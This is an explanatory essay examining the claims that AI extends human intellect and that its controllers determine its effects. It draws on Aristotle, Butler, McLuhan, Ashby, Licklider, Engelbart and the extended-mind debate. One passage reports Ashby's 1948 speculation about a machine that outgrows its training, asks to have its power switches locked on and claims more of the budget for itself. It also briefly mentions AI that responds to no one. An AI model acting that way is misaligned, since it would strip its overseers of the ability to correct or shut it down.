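# Whether AI extends human intellect, and whether its controllers determine its effects

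## What do the two claims say?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that would otherwise require human thought, such as answering questions, writing programs, recognising faces or planning a delivery route. The best known at present are language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. They compose answers by predicting one small piece of text at a time. A system prompt is standing instructions that a developer or deploying firm places before the user's text, usually where the user can't see them. An AI agent is a language model that has access to other software, such as a browser or mailbox, and runs in a loop, choosing its own next step towards a goal.

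People who argue about what AI systems are and who is responsible for them often make two claims together. The extension claim is that AI enlarges human thinking and is not a separate agent. The controller claim is that those who control AI decide whether its effects are good or harmful. A controller here is any person or institution able to decide what an AI system does, for whom, or whether it runs. This includes users as well as developers, employers and states. Each claim has several versions, and it is easy to defend a modest one and then draw conclusions that only an ambitious one would support.

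### Who makes the claims

Fei-Fei Li has made both claims. She is a Stanford computer scientist who created ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures behind much of modern image recognition. In *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, an interview in the spring 2024 issue of Issues in Science and Technology, she said that developing AI in a human-centred way means recognising it as a tool, and that tools "don't have independent values—their values are human values". She declined to speak of AI's future because, she said, nobody speaks of the future of electricity or steam, and she concluded that "the dangers and the hopes of our future rely on people". The technology site TechRadar ran the line about values as a quote of the day in August (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). On Lenny's Podcast (2025), Li put the second claim more broadly, saying that whatever AI does, now or later, "is up to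 us".

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made both claims in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". According to AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), he presented AI as a chance to enhance human intelligence and so improve results in study, work, creativity and health. He also dismissed the fear that AI might decide to kill humanity as "a profound category error", because AI is mathematics and code, "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". Andreessen thought the fear persists because the idea that our own technology will rise up and destroy us is deeply coded into our culture (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). When the essay appeared, most people who used AI were typing messages to a chatbot and reading the replies.

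Both speakers say "people", which can mean human beings in general or the particular people who control AI. Andreessen's four verbs can refer to four different groups: engineers build a model, shareholders own it, a schoolteacher uses it, and the firm that runs the servers can switch it off. If there is nobody else to decide what AI does, it is close to a truism that human beings in general decide it. Saying that the people in control decide it is a claim about power, and possibly an unwelcome one for everyone else. Li seems aware of the difference. In an interview with Ferriss (2025), she described people as the makers of AI, its users and those it affects, then added that people "should have a say in AI", which would be a pointless demand if they all had one already.

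### Three readings of the extension claim

On the weakest reading of the claim that AI extends human intellect, AI makes people more capable. A translator with a language model, for example, translates more pages, or translates them better, than she would without it. Experiments can settle this case by case by comparing people's work with and without the system. This reading covers both augmentation, where the person still does part of the thinking, and outsourcing, where she hands over the whole task. It even applies to helpers that are clearly not extensions of anyone, such as a good solicitor, who makes her client more capable but remains a separate agent with her own judgement.

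A more ambitious reading is that AI becomes part of the person's thinking. Someone who works through a long multiplication on paper is arguably thinking with the paper, and loses most or all of that ability without it. An extender is an outside aid coupled this closely to a person's thinking. Higher output doesn't show that an AI system is an extender, since a solicitor can also raise a client's output without becoming part of the client's thinking. Whether the system is one depends on how the person and the system work together and what happens when someone takes the system away.

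The remaining reading is that AI has no goals except those people give it. Andreessen's "category error" passage depends on this reading. He reasoned that AI, unlike animals, has not come through billions of years of evolution and so has no motives that could set it against us. In *AI Is NOT A Threat*, the essayist samdhar argues that because humans set the purpose of any AI system before they develop it, AI is "merely an extension of human intelligence". This does not follow, since a thermostat has no aims beyond those of whoever set it, yet it extends nobody's intellect. The premise is also disputed. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, for example, holds that AI is an agent and not a tool.

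Sometimes the claim is a wish. OpenAI (2015) declared at its founding that AI "should be an extension of individual human wills". "Should" allows that AI may turn out otherwise. The statement also concerns wills rather than intellect, and a system can carry out what a person wants without improving how she thinks. In the same sentence, OpenAI called for AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as possible". In the press release that Conn (2015) reproduced that day in *OpenAI Announced*, the phrase was "as is possible safely". Under either wording, somebody has to decide who gets the technology and on what terms, which is the subject of the controller claim.

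### Three strengths of the controller claim

The weakest version of the second claim is that the people who control AI influence its effects, which hardly anyone denies. For example, a clinic and a fraud ring will use the same language model for different things.

A stronger version is that controllers matter more than the technology. *AI isn't what we should be worried about*, published in The Conversation in April 2025, makes a similar claim. In it, a scholar of posthumanism (a movement concerned with the merging of humans and technology) argues that dread of AI distracts from human nature and from the companies and individuals who stand to gain by misusing AI. The examples given are firms that train models on books and art without permission, surveillance in classrooms, and police and military uses.

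In its strongest form, the claim that AI's controllers determine its effects means that the technology itself contributes nothing to them. This applies the neutrality thesis to AI. The thesis holds that artefacts carry no values and only their uses can be good or bad. samdhar gives the examples of a knife and an atomic bomb, arguing that someone has to use either one "with a purpose in mind" before anybody can call it a boon or a curse.

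Li has stated the claim at more than one of these strengths. She told Issues in Science and Technology that when she feels low about the future it is because of people, "not because of this technology". But she then listed among her worries "the unfair role power and money play", which she said AI can instigate or enhance. A technology that instigates a problem contributes to it. She also expected unintended consequences, including for democracy. People can be blamed for failing to foresee those consequences, but their intentions do not explain them.

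The best-known qualification of the controller claim is older than any of these statements. It comes from *Stephen Hawking* (2014), an article in The Independent prompted by the film *Transcendence* and written by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wrote that the short-term impact of AI "depends on who controls it", while the long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". The first half is the controller claim. The second half limits that claim to AI that can be controlled, because a system that responds to nobody has no controllers. samdhar objects that the dangers the four listed, such as AI outwitting financial markets or manipulating leaders, are all cases of technology producing outcomes that humans value. That may be a fair reading of the list, but it doesn't address the second half, since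 some human could value an outcome that no human could have stopped.

### Why neither claim implies the other

Suppose a tax office runs an AI agent overnight to recover unpaid fines. The agent searches the records, chooses whom to pursue, drafts the letters and sends them. It does exactly what the office wants, but no official thinks with it, and if it stopped tomorrow no official would reason any worse. It is a separate agent, though an obedient one, so the extension claim is false of it. The controller claim fits it well, because a different head of office could set the same agent to finding people who are owed a refund. The agent does satisfy the reading about aims, because its only aims are those the office gave it. That is a reason to think this reading describes obedience rather than extension.

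Suppose people use a writing aid so constantly that it has become part of how they compose a sentence. They write better with it than they did before, and it pursues no goals. But everyone who relies on it for a year becomes worse at writing without it, whether the owner is a corporation, a public library or the user herself. All three readings of the extension claim are true of this aid, at least while it is switched on. The stronger versions of the controller claim are false, because changing the owner doesn't change the harm. A defender might answer that a responsible owner would redesign the aid or withdraw it. The owner's power to withdraw it does save the weakest version of the claim. But redesign removes the harm by changing the technology, so a defender who relies on it concedes that the harm came from the technology and not from who owned it.

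The example is invented, but Li shares the worry. In a podcast interview reported in The Next Web's *Fei-Fei Li*, she said the worst outcome of AI in schools would be a generation whose agency and motivation to learn had been "taken away by tools". She was equally worried about schools that forbid the tools, and thought AI worked well for a student who already wants to learn and is stuck. So in her view the harm depends partly on the student, and it does not obviously depend on who owns the chatbot.

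### Changing one thing at a time

These cases suggest a way to test whether controllers determine an AI system's effects. A researcher could change the controller while keeping the system the same, then do the reverse, and see whether the effects change each time.

The test needs a line between the system and the controller's choices. A workable one treats the trained model and the software around it as the system, and the system prompt, the permissions and the choice of customers as the controller's doing. A developer that retrains its model is then a controller who has changed the system. The line is somewhat artificial, but without it every fault in a system would count by definition as its developer's choice, and the controller claim would need no evidence. Developers also don't choose everything a model does. In deep learning, the technique behind current models, engineers don't write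 the algorithm by hand. OpenAI said in 2015 that they instead design structures that can take the form of many different algorithms depending on the data.

The table below gives invented harm scores for two systems, each under two controllers, from 0 (no harm) to 100 (the worst harm).

| Invented harm scores | Careful controller | Hostile controller |
|---|---|---|
| Limited system (drafts text on request) | 5 | 10 |
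| Capable system (works alone for days as an agent) | 10 | 90 |

Harm rises by 85 points from the top left of the table, where it is 5, to the bottom right, where it is 90. If the controller changes first, harm rises from 5 to 10, and the new system then raises it to 90, so the controller accounts for 5 points and the system for 80. If the system changes first, it accounts for 5 points and the controller for 80. Nothing in the table favours one order over the other.

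This is because the two causes interact, so the effect of changing one depends on the state of the other. The interaction is the effect of the controller swap on the capable system minus its effect on the limited one, or (90 − 10) − (10 − 5) = 75. Those 75 points come from the two changes together. If the bottom-right score had been 15, the interaction would have been zero. Each swap would have added 5 points whichever came first, and we could have said how much each cause contributed.

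Geneticists had this argument about genes and environments long ago. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (1974) described two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall is due to each.

Averaging over many cases does not help, because the average depends on how common each case is. Suppose nine in ten controllers are careful and the two systems are equally common. With the scores above, changing the system adds 12.5 points of harm on average and changing the controller adds 42.5, so controllers appear to matter more than three times as much. Now suppose instead that careful and hostile controllers are equally common and nine in ten systems are limited. Changing the system then adds 42.5 points and changing the controller adds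 12.5, so the system appears to matter more, though no score in the table has changed. *Diversity and its causes*, a review of Lewontin's work, makes the same point about heritability: the share of variation that a study assigns to genes depends on the genes and environments in the population it sampled. Northcott returned to the question more than thirty years after Lewontin and concluded that analysis of variance, the standard statistical method for dividing up variation in this way, is ill-suited to measuring the strength of causes.

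For the invented scores, the weakest version of the controller claim is true because the two numbers in each row differ, and the strongest is false because the two numbers in each column differ too. The middle version, that controllers matter more than the technology, can't be settled in general, only for particular comparisons. For example, with the capable system in place, replacing the careful controller with the hostile one adds 80 points. Real events seldom allow even that comparison, because we usually learn only one of the four scores from an accident or an abuse, and people disagree about the other three.

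Some systems would add a row with the same harm under either controller. That harm might be 30 for the writing aid and 95 for a system that no longer responds to anyone.

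## How old is the idea that tools extend people?

The idea that a tool can be part of the person who uses it goes back at least to Aristotle, who discussed it in the fourth century BC while explaining how to run a household. Victorian writers applied it to machines, and a psychiatrist, a psychologist and an engineer applied it to computers between 1956 and 1962. Most of these authors expected people to keep choosing the goals, though several gave reasons to doubt this.

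### Aristotle's servants and shuttles

Aristotle, in *Politics*, sorted instruments into living ones, such as a ship pilot's look-out man, and lifeless ones, such as the rudder. He then imagined lifeless instruments that did their own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others". If a shuttle, the part of a loom that carries the thread across, could weave without a hand to guide it, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves". Aristotle grouped obeying with anticipating, but they are quite different, because a shuttle that anticipated the weaver would have to predict which pattern she wanted, and could be wrong, instead of waiting for her to choose.

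Aristotle used the shuttle to explain why households had slaves. The slave, he wrote, is part of the master, "a living but separated part of his bodily frame", and where the relation is natural the two have a common interest. But he also thought that a slave could follow reasoning, and he knew that some of his contemporaries considered slavery unjust. So his example of a human extension was another human being with purposes of his own. In modern terms, the master outsourced both the work and the thinking it required. He needed only to know how to order what the slave knew how to do, and rich masters left even that to stewards while they occupied themselves with philosophy or politics.

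### Butler's two accounts of machines

The English writer Samuel Butler read Darwin's *Origin of Species* while running a sheep farm in New Zealand. He applied evolution to machines in two newspaper pieces that reached opposite conclusions. Both appear in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914).

In "Darwin among the Machines", a letter of June 1863 signed "Cellarius", Samuel Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He suggested that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. People keep improving the useful machines, and he thought each improvement added to a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would be to them what intellect has been to us. The machines would still need people to feed, repair and reproduce them, so Butler expected them to treat us about as kindly as we treat horses and dogs.

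People bring this about themselves by building the more useful machine each time and spending more of their lives tending it, so no machine has to want anything. Butler advised destroying every machine at once. He added that if readers thought this impossible, that proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". His conclusion is hasty, since we couldn't give up sewers either and nobody thinks they rule us.

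Two years later, in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"), Butler called the view of "a previous correspondent of this paper", meaning himself, mistaken. He now argued that machines are extra limbs. In his account, an ape that picked up a stick added to its body, and its descendants became "machinate" mammals, who keep their memory in a pocket-book and count an umbrella among their organs. A railway train is a "seven-leagued foot which five hundred may own at once". Butler presented these as thoughts he had over a late whisky, but he admitted writing the piece "upon tea" and with deliberation in his covering letter, which his editor printed beside "Darwin among the Machines".

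The two pieces differ little on the facts. In both, people and machines depend on each other and change together. But Butler drew the boundary of the person in a different place in each, and he offered no observation that would favour one boundary over the other. It would matter whether people still decide what the machines do. In 1865 he assumed that they do, because he treated machines as limbs, and a limb moves when its owner wants it to.

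Butler noticed that some people have more of these extra limbs than others. A "really well-developed specimen" of the human race, he wrote, has "a large box upon wheels, two horses, and a coachman". The coachman, like Aristotle's slave, is a person whom someone else counts as a limb. Butler thought the main varieties of mankind were now the rich and the poor, since only a rich man could attach a steamship to himself. This is satire, and he said that the man with a thousand horsepower was more highly organised, not better. But it shows how an invention can extend human powers in general while widening the gap between individuals. Pieper (2024), in *Technology as a Strategy of the Human?*, similarly asks whether to think of energy technologies and AI as a strategy of humans towards nature or of some humans over others.

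In the satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler gave the two accounts to rival authors in an imaginary country. One warns that machines are overtaking their makers, because "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". The other replies that a machine is a supplementary limb. The Erewhonians side with the first author and destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. Even the author who defends machines fears that easier living might cause the human body to degenerate.

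Butler seems to have found the limb account more useful. In a later preface to *Erewhon*, he said that it had led him to the theory in his book *Life and Habit* (1877), which he still believed to be sound.

### Kapp, McLuhan and the cost of an extension

Ernst Kapp, a German philosopher who had emigrated to Texas, turned the comparison between tools and organs into a theory. *Operations of Culture*, an essay on his work, calls his 1877 book arguably the first philosophy of technology. In its opening pages, Kapp took up the socialist Ferdinand Lassalle's remark that "absolute self-production" is the most profound point in humankind (Kapp, 2018, *Selections from Elements of a Philosophy of Technology*). Kapp used his own term, organ projection, for the idea that people unconsciously give the things they make the form and function of their own bodies, so a bent finger becomes a hook, the hollow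 of a hand becomes a bowl, and nerves become telegraph cables.

Brey (2000), in *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties*, tested such theories against counterexamples. Kapp's version fails because fishing nets, books and aeroplanes do not look much like any organ. A looser version, in which a tool only has to do something that an organ does, fails because electric lights give light and no part of a human being does. Brey instead proposed that all artefacts add to the means by which people carry out their intentions. This claim has no obvious counterexamples, partly because it is broad enough to cover both a hammer and an obedient agent. It also assumes that the intentions belong to people, so it can't be evidence that they will continue to.

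In *Understanding Media* (1964), the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan described clothing as an extension of the skin, the wheel as an extension of the foot and electric media as an extension of the nervous system. He thought that each extension had a drawback. In a line quoted by The New Atlantis, he wrote that any extension "affects the whole psychic and social complex".

The drawback McLuhan described most fully was numbness, an idea he borrowed from medical research on stress. In his example, people who have to carry more goods faster put the strain on their feet, and they relieve it by inventing the wheel. The wheel then speeds up everything else, and the nervous system can bear the new intensity only by numbing the part of the body that the wheel has extended. McLuhan called this a self-amputation. He had no measurements of it, and it's hard to say what would count as one. His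 complaint differs from Plato's older one, that writing would weaken memory through disuse, because numbness in McLuhan's sense keeps people from noticing what a tool is doing to them.

McLuhan thought that people also end up serving the tools that extend them. He called the cowboy the servomechanism of his horse and the executive the servomechanism of his clock. A servomechanism is a device that keeps adjusting itself in response to signals, as a ship's automatic steering does.

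McLuhan also saw that one person can own another's extension. He asked "Who owns your extended eyes?" in a passage that Brey quotes, and he warned against companies that profit by "taking a lease on our eyes and ears and nerves". If he was right, an aid can be part of how someone thinks while a company decides how the aid behaves. At least when someone else is the controller, anyone who accepts both the extension claim and the controller claim should be alarmed by the combination.

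### Ashby's amplifier

W. Ross Ashby was an English psychiatrist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In his 1956 paper "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", he argued that engineers could amplify intelligence much as they already amplified physical power.

A power amplifier takes in a little power and puts out a lot. A crane driver, for example, pushes a lever with a few ounces of force and the crane lifts tons. The lifting force comes from the engine, and the driver's push only controls how the engine's power is released.

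Ashby then treated problem-solving as selection. A chess player selects one move from the legal ones, and a crossword solver selects one word from the dictionary. Intelligence tests mostly measure how well people select. So intellectual power might be the power to select appropriately, and if a machine can amplify selection, it can amplify intelligence.

Selection can be measured in bits. Picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. Suppose a postmaster chooses one of 1,024 possible designs for a sorting machine, which takes 10 bits of selection. The machine then sorts a million parcels into two bins, with either bin equally likely for each parcel, which takes a million bits. The postmaster has put in 10 bits and got out a million. Ashby insisted that selection has to come from somewhere, and here the machine gets the rest from the labels it reads, much as the crane gets its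 power from the engine.

Ashby proposed tackling problems that no designer can solve by combining a source of random variation with a test. Random variation will eventually produce the right answer, along with a vast number of wrong ones, so the hard part is rejecting the wrong ones. He had already built a small machine, the homeostat, that worked this way. Each of its four connected units had a switch with 25 positions, which gives 25⁴, or 390,625, arrangements. Whenever a unit's reading drifted out of bounds, its switch moved to another random position, until the whole machine was stable. The amplifier would become stable only when it reached a solution. One of Ashby's examples was an economist who wants unemployment and violent crime below certain levels and family incomes above another.

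Blind search is far too slow for this unless the machine can keep its partial successes. Suppose a solution must meet 20 conditions and a random trial has an even chance of meeting each. Meeting all 20 at once takes 2²⁰ trials on average, or about a million. If the machine can work on one condition at a time and keep each success, it needs about 40. Real problems are often hard to divide this way. Lowering unemployment, for example, may push another figure out of range.

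Ashby's amplifier makes people more capable by outsourcing the search for a solution. His argument depends on somebody supplying the set of options and the test. Once the economist has written down the conditions, her part is done. If the machine succeeds, she gets a policy that she could not have found, but she has done no more thinking than before and may not understand why the policy works.

### Licklider's working day

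J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, wanted a closer partnership. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work, and he reported the results in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960). He was the only subject and knew that the sample was inadequate, but he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on "getting into a position to think". He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and then saw the answer at once. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he spent several hours making the figures comparable and a few seconds learning what he needed from them.

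If a computer had done all of that preparation instantly, Licklider could have done nearly seven times as much thinking (1/0.15) in the same hours. This is an upper limit, and it assumes that he learned nothing from plotting the graphs. He also admitted that his choice of problems depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on whether the clerical work was feasible, so a computer might also have changed which problems he attempted.

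Licklider's model for symbiosis was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. He contrasted this with "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from J. D. North. In older man-machine systems, the human operator supplied "the initiative, the direction, the integration, and the criterion", and the machinery merely extended an arm or an eye. Automation had since reversed this in some large computer-centred systems, where people mainly did the jobs that engineers had found infeasible to automate. Licklider suggested that North might call these "humanly extended machines". He wanted neither arrangement. In his symbiosis, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work that prepares for an insight. Citing him in support of the extension claim therefore requires care, because he introduced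 symbiosis by distinguishing it from extension.

Licklider did not expect the symbiosis between people and computers to last. He thought it "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of what we consider its own work, and he conceded the distant future of thinking to "machines alone". A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines alone could not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He calculated that this left about five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative and exciting in intellectual history.

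### Engelbart's system and the brick

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, gave the most detailed account of what makes up an extended person. In his 1962 report "Augmenting Human Intellect", he defined the title phrase as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as she needs to, and find solutions.

Engelbart named four means of extending human abilities. Artefacts are physical objects such as pencils and computers. Language includes the concepts a person uses to divide up the world and the words and symbols she attaches to them. Methodology is her stock of procedures, and training enables her to use the other three. Engelbart treated the person and these means as one system, which he called H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artefacts and methodology in which he is trained. Someone who grew up without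 cars or telephones could be born with the same abilities as a city dweller and still be unable to drive through traffic, even if he were given a car.

The system works through a hierarchy of processes. To write a memo, a person plans it, composes the text and produces a clean copy. Composing includes choosing words and writing them down, which takes many small movements of the hand. The person performs some steps alone, the artefact performs others, and many combine the two. Because the higher processes are built from the lower ones, a change near the bottom can reorganise everything above it. Engelbart imagined a writing machine that let its user quickly assemble a new draft from pieces of old ones. It would save her typing and also change how she planned, because she could try several arrangements of an argument before settling on one.

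To show the effect in reverse, Engelbart and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick, wrote a passage with it, and compared the result with typing and ordinary handwriting. The brick made them slower and less precise, they had to write larger if they wanted to hurry, and writing the passage twice tired the arm. Engelbart expected that a civilisation that had never had a handier writing tool would keep fewer records, calculate less and give up sooner on long arguments. The demonstration supports only the claim that a clumsy tool makes writing slower and more tiring. His prediction about civilisation is speculation, though reasonable.

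Engelbart borrowed the idea of amplified intelligence from Ashby, but he wrote that the amplified intelligence belongs to the H-LAM/T system, meaning a person together with the language, artifacts and methods they are trained to use. He was explicit that he did not mean any increase in native intelligence. This makes the claim that tools extend people easier to defend, since the system can become more intelligent even if the person does not. It also leaves open how the person would manage without the rest of the system.

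### Who keeps the goals?

Engelbart showed no doubt that the person in his system would remain the one setting the goals. His report is about helping people understand problems they already have, and the artefacts in it don't pursue any goals. Aristotle didn't doubt it either when he wrote about shuttles that could weave by themselves.

Kapp worried more. According to Brey, he thought technology serves people only while it projects from their own faculties, and that technology built to fit a larger technological system ends up limiting their freedom. The philosopher David Rothenberg, whose 1993 book *Hand's End* Brey also discusses, noticed that tools also change what their users want. Someone who buys a car to shorten her journey to work may move further out of town, and then she needs the car. Her goals are still her own, but she would not have had them without the car. Butler's letter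 of 1863 and McLuhan's remarks about the clock describe more extreme versions, in which people organise their lives around what the machines need. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and the writer C. S. Lewis worried instead about the power that some people would gain over others.

The two authors who expected the most from thinking machines also had the most direct doubts. Licklider wrote that people would set the goals and supply the motivations, "of course, at least in the early years", but he didn't say what would happen after that.

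In "Design for a Brain", a 1948 article for the magazine *Electronic Engineering*, Ashby wrote that the most serious danger in a machine that developed beyond its makers would be its selfishness, because it would judge an action by how the results affected itself, not us. Its makers would train it heavily to benefit them, but he expected it to recover from that training sooner or later if it really developed powers of its own. He imagined a society that relied on such a machine for economic planning. The machine would reasonably recommend that people bury it deep underground for safety and lock its power switches on, and it would assign more and more of the national budget to its own improvement. Ashby suggested that the simplest way to find out how this would end was to build one and see.

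## In what sense could an AI system extend a mind?

Engelbart attributed amplified intelligence to the whole system of a person, her tools and her training, but he didn't say that her pencil was part of her mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers came close to saying so in 1998, and most arguments about whether AI becomes part of anyone's thinking still start from their paper.

### Otto's notebook

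*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in her imagination or press a button to turn it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who estimated that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including the time to select the button. Kirsh and Maglio also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape would fit, which they could otherwise have worked out in their heads.

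Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They thought the implant's work would clearly count as thinking. The button does the same work, and the only relevant difference they could find was that it lies outside the player's skull. From this they drew a rule that Clark calls the parity principle: when part of the world does something we would readily call thinking if it happened in someone's head, that part of the world is part of the person's thinking.

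Clark and Chalmers's other example extends the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. If a twin of Otto had written 51st Street by mistake, he would walk to 51st Street, even if the two men's brains and bodies were identical.

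Critics often reply that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook. *Memento's Revenge*, Clark's later answer to critics, calls this the "Otto 2-step". Clark points out that nobody describes Inga as first believing that the address is in her memory and then consulting her memory to find it. Otto uses his notebook just as automatically, so the extra step lengthens the explanation without improving it.

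Not every useful resource counts as part of a person's mind. Clark, quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet* (Smart, 2017), says a theory would have little value if it credited him with knowing the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* because he had paid the instalments and found room for it in his garage. Clark and Chalmers listed four features of Otto's use of his notebook: he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant, he can get at the information easily, he accepts it automatically, and he consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down. They doubted that the fourth was necessary, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. Clark later kept the other three as conditions of availability, easy access and automatic endorsement.

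### Coupled to thinking, or part of it

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that something can be closely coupled to thinking without being thinking. The heart, for example, is coupled to the brain more reliably than any notebook, and thinking stops soon after the heart does, but nobody supposes that the heart thinks. Otto's notebook might likewise help him remember without doing any of the remembering.

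Clark and Chalmers have a fairly good way to distinguish Otto's notebook from his heart. Otto needs a working heart to think at all, whatever he believes, while the notebook explains why he walked to 53rd Street and not 51st. But a road sign also explains why a driver turned left, and it isn't part of her mind. The conditions of availability, access and endorsement rule out the sign, but Adams and Aizawa can still ask why meeting those conditions should turn an aid to thinking into part of thinking.

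Adams and Aizawa also argued, in 2001, that notebooks differ from brains because marks on paper get their meaning from convention, whereas brain states don't. Clark replied that someone might imagine a Venn diagram, in which overlapping circles stand for sets with members in common. The overlap has its meaning by convention, yet imagining the diagram is surely thinking. He also imagined Martians who store pictures of printed words in their brains and read them later, and he thought we would count the pictures as part of their memory. Adams and Aizawa had admitted that it was unclear how much of a thought process must have meaning of its own. That admission weakens their objection, but it gives no reason to count the notebook as part of a mind.

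Adams and Aizawa's remaining argument was that there would probably be no single science of extended memory. Human memory shows regularities, such as people recalling the first and last items on a list better than the middle ones and grouping items into chunks. Adams and Aizawa saw little chance of finding such regularities across notebooks, photograph albums and tattoos. Clark answered that nobody can settle this without empirical research, and that geochemistry exists even though chemistry and geology use different methods. He also suspected that the brain's own mechanisms differ from one another as much as they differ from a notebook.

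The parity principle requires only that we judge both cases the same way, so a critic can also apply it in reverse. Someone who is certain that looking things up in a notebook isn't remembering could conclude that the same process inside a skull wouldn't be remembering either. O'Regan concluded in a doctoral thesis on the extended mind that the debate over where meaning comes from had stagnated because neither side had a decisive argument left.

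### Extended, replaced, accompanied or taught

Whether a person depends on an aid is easier to study than whether the aid is part of her mind. In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) define a cognitive extender as a physical or virtual thing outside a person that is coupled to her in a way that enables or improves her thinking, "such that all – or more than – its positive effect is lost" when it is absent.

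Suppose a student scores 60 on a test without an AI system and 80 with it, so the system's effect is 20 points. After a year, someone takes it away. If she scores 60 again, she has lost the whole effect and the system was an extender. If she scores 50, she has lost more than the effect, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold call atrophy. If she scores 70, she has kept half the gain, presumably because she learned something. So an aid that teaches its user well doesn't fully meet the definition of an extender, although most people would prefer it.

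The definition is still open to the coupling objection. A climber near the summit of Everest thinks better with bottled oxygen and loses the benefit when the bottle runs out, but oxygen isn't part of her mind. Hernández-Orallo and Vold exclude drugs and similar aids because, they argue, an extender must hold some of the "vehicles of our mental representations" outside the head. Adams and Aizawa deny that a notebook does this. The removal test can therefore show that someone depends on a system for her thinking, but not whether the system does any of that thinking.

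Hernández-Orallo and Vold use A for a person and E for a system. They write A[E] for a person whom the system extends, A + E for a person working beside it, A ← E for a person it replaces, and AE for a person who has learned from it and no longer needs it. Their example is translation. They don't give a translation case for A + E, but one is easy to supply.

| Notation | A translator and a translation system | What she loses if the system goes |
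|---|---|---|
| A ← E | The system translates a whole novel and the publisher prints the result | None of her skill, though she had already lost the commission |
| A + E | She translates half the chapters and the system translates the rest | The system's chapters, while hers stay as good as before |
| A[E] | She works with the system sentence by sentence, delegating some and correcting its mistakes | The improvement in her own work, and possibly more |
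| AE | She has studied its translations and adopted its better solutions | Nothing, because she now finds such solutions herself |

The software could be identical in every row. Whether it extends her depends on how she uses it, so we can't say whether a system extends people without knowing which people and for what. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect A[E] to translate better than either the person or the system could alone, provided that she knows a little of both languages and can see where the system fails. Experiments on people working with AI have tested similar predictions. Hernández-Orallo and Vold also stress that E must lack autonomy. If the system took charge of the project, it would be collaborating with her instead of extending her.

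Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen drew a related distinction in 2017, in a passage that Hernández-Orallo and Vold quote. A person can outsource a problem to a computer, or the computer can help her by "changing the operations and representations we use to think". Carter and Nielsen thought the second kind of help was much deeper. The translator might notice, from the system's work, that a dozen puns she had treated separately all present the same problem. She would still see this with the computer switched off, which is why Hernández-Orallo and Vold classify such cases as internalisation.

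They doubt that people can always learn from AI like this. As systems become more powerful, they may work with concepts that people can't grasp. People could still use such a system as an extender, because they would need to learn only its interface, much as someone who uses a calculator needs to know what the buttons do. The parity principle is hard to apply to this kind of extension. Under the principle, we ask whether we would call a process thinking if it happened in a head, but if no head could carry out the process, we have no familiar case to compare it with.

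### Does a present-day assistant qualify?

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably fail several of their tests unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Many people now consult a language model on their phones all day, so this exception is now more common.

AI assistants mostly meet the availability condition. But Smart noticed that Otto carries his beliefs with him in his notebook, whereas a phone usually gives access to information stored elsewhere, and only while the network is working. The same is true of an assistant that runs on a company's servers. Clark and Chalmers wouldn't worry about an occasional failure, since Inga loses access to her memory whenever she is asleep. The interruption would be more serious if the company withdrew the model altogether.

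Access is easy too, but the words "53rd Street" are in Otto's notebook before he opens it, whereas a language model composes its answer when the user asks and may give a different one if she words the question differently. That makes it harder to claim that she believed the answer all along. Unless she put the information there herself, she has also never accepted it before, and Clark and Chalmers left open whether belief requires that.

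Automatic endorsement is the hardest condition for an AI system to meet. Clark required that people usually accept what the resource gives them without the scrutiny they would apply to someone else's opinion, and he ruled out Google on a mobile phone for this reason. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) applies the condition to language models and concludes that a well-used one is "consulted, not extended". It cites tests from 2024 in which models mostly claimed to be 80 to 100 per cent confident, whether or not they were right. Newer models may judge their own reliability better, but a careful user would still check anything important.

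Suppose two nurses ask the same assistant about drug doses, and one checks every answer while the other copies them down unchecked. By the 1998 conditions, only the nurse who copies the answers has an extended mind. People who say that AI extends human intellect generally mean it as praise, but here it would describe the nurse who is thinking less.

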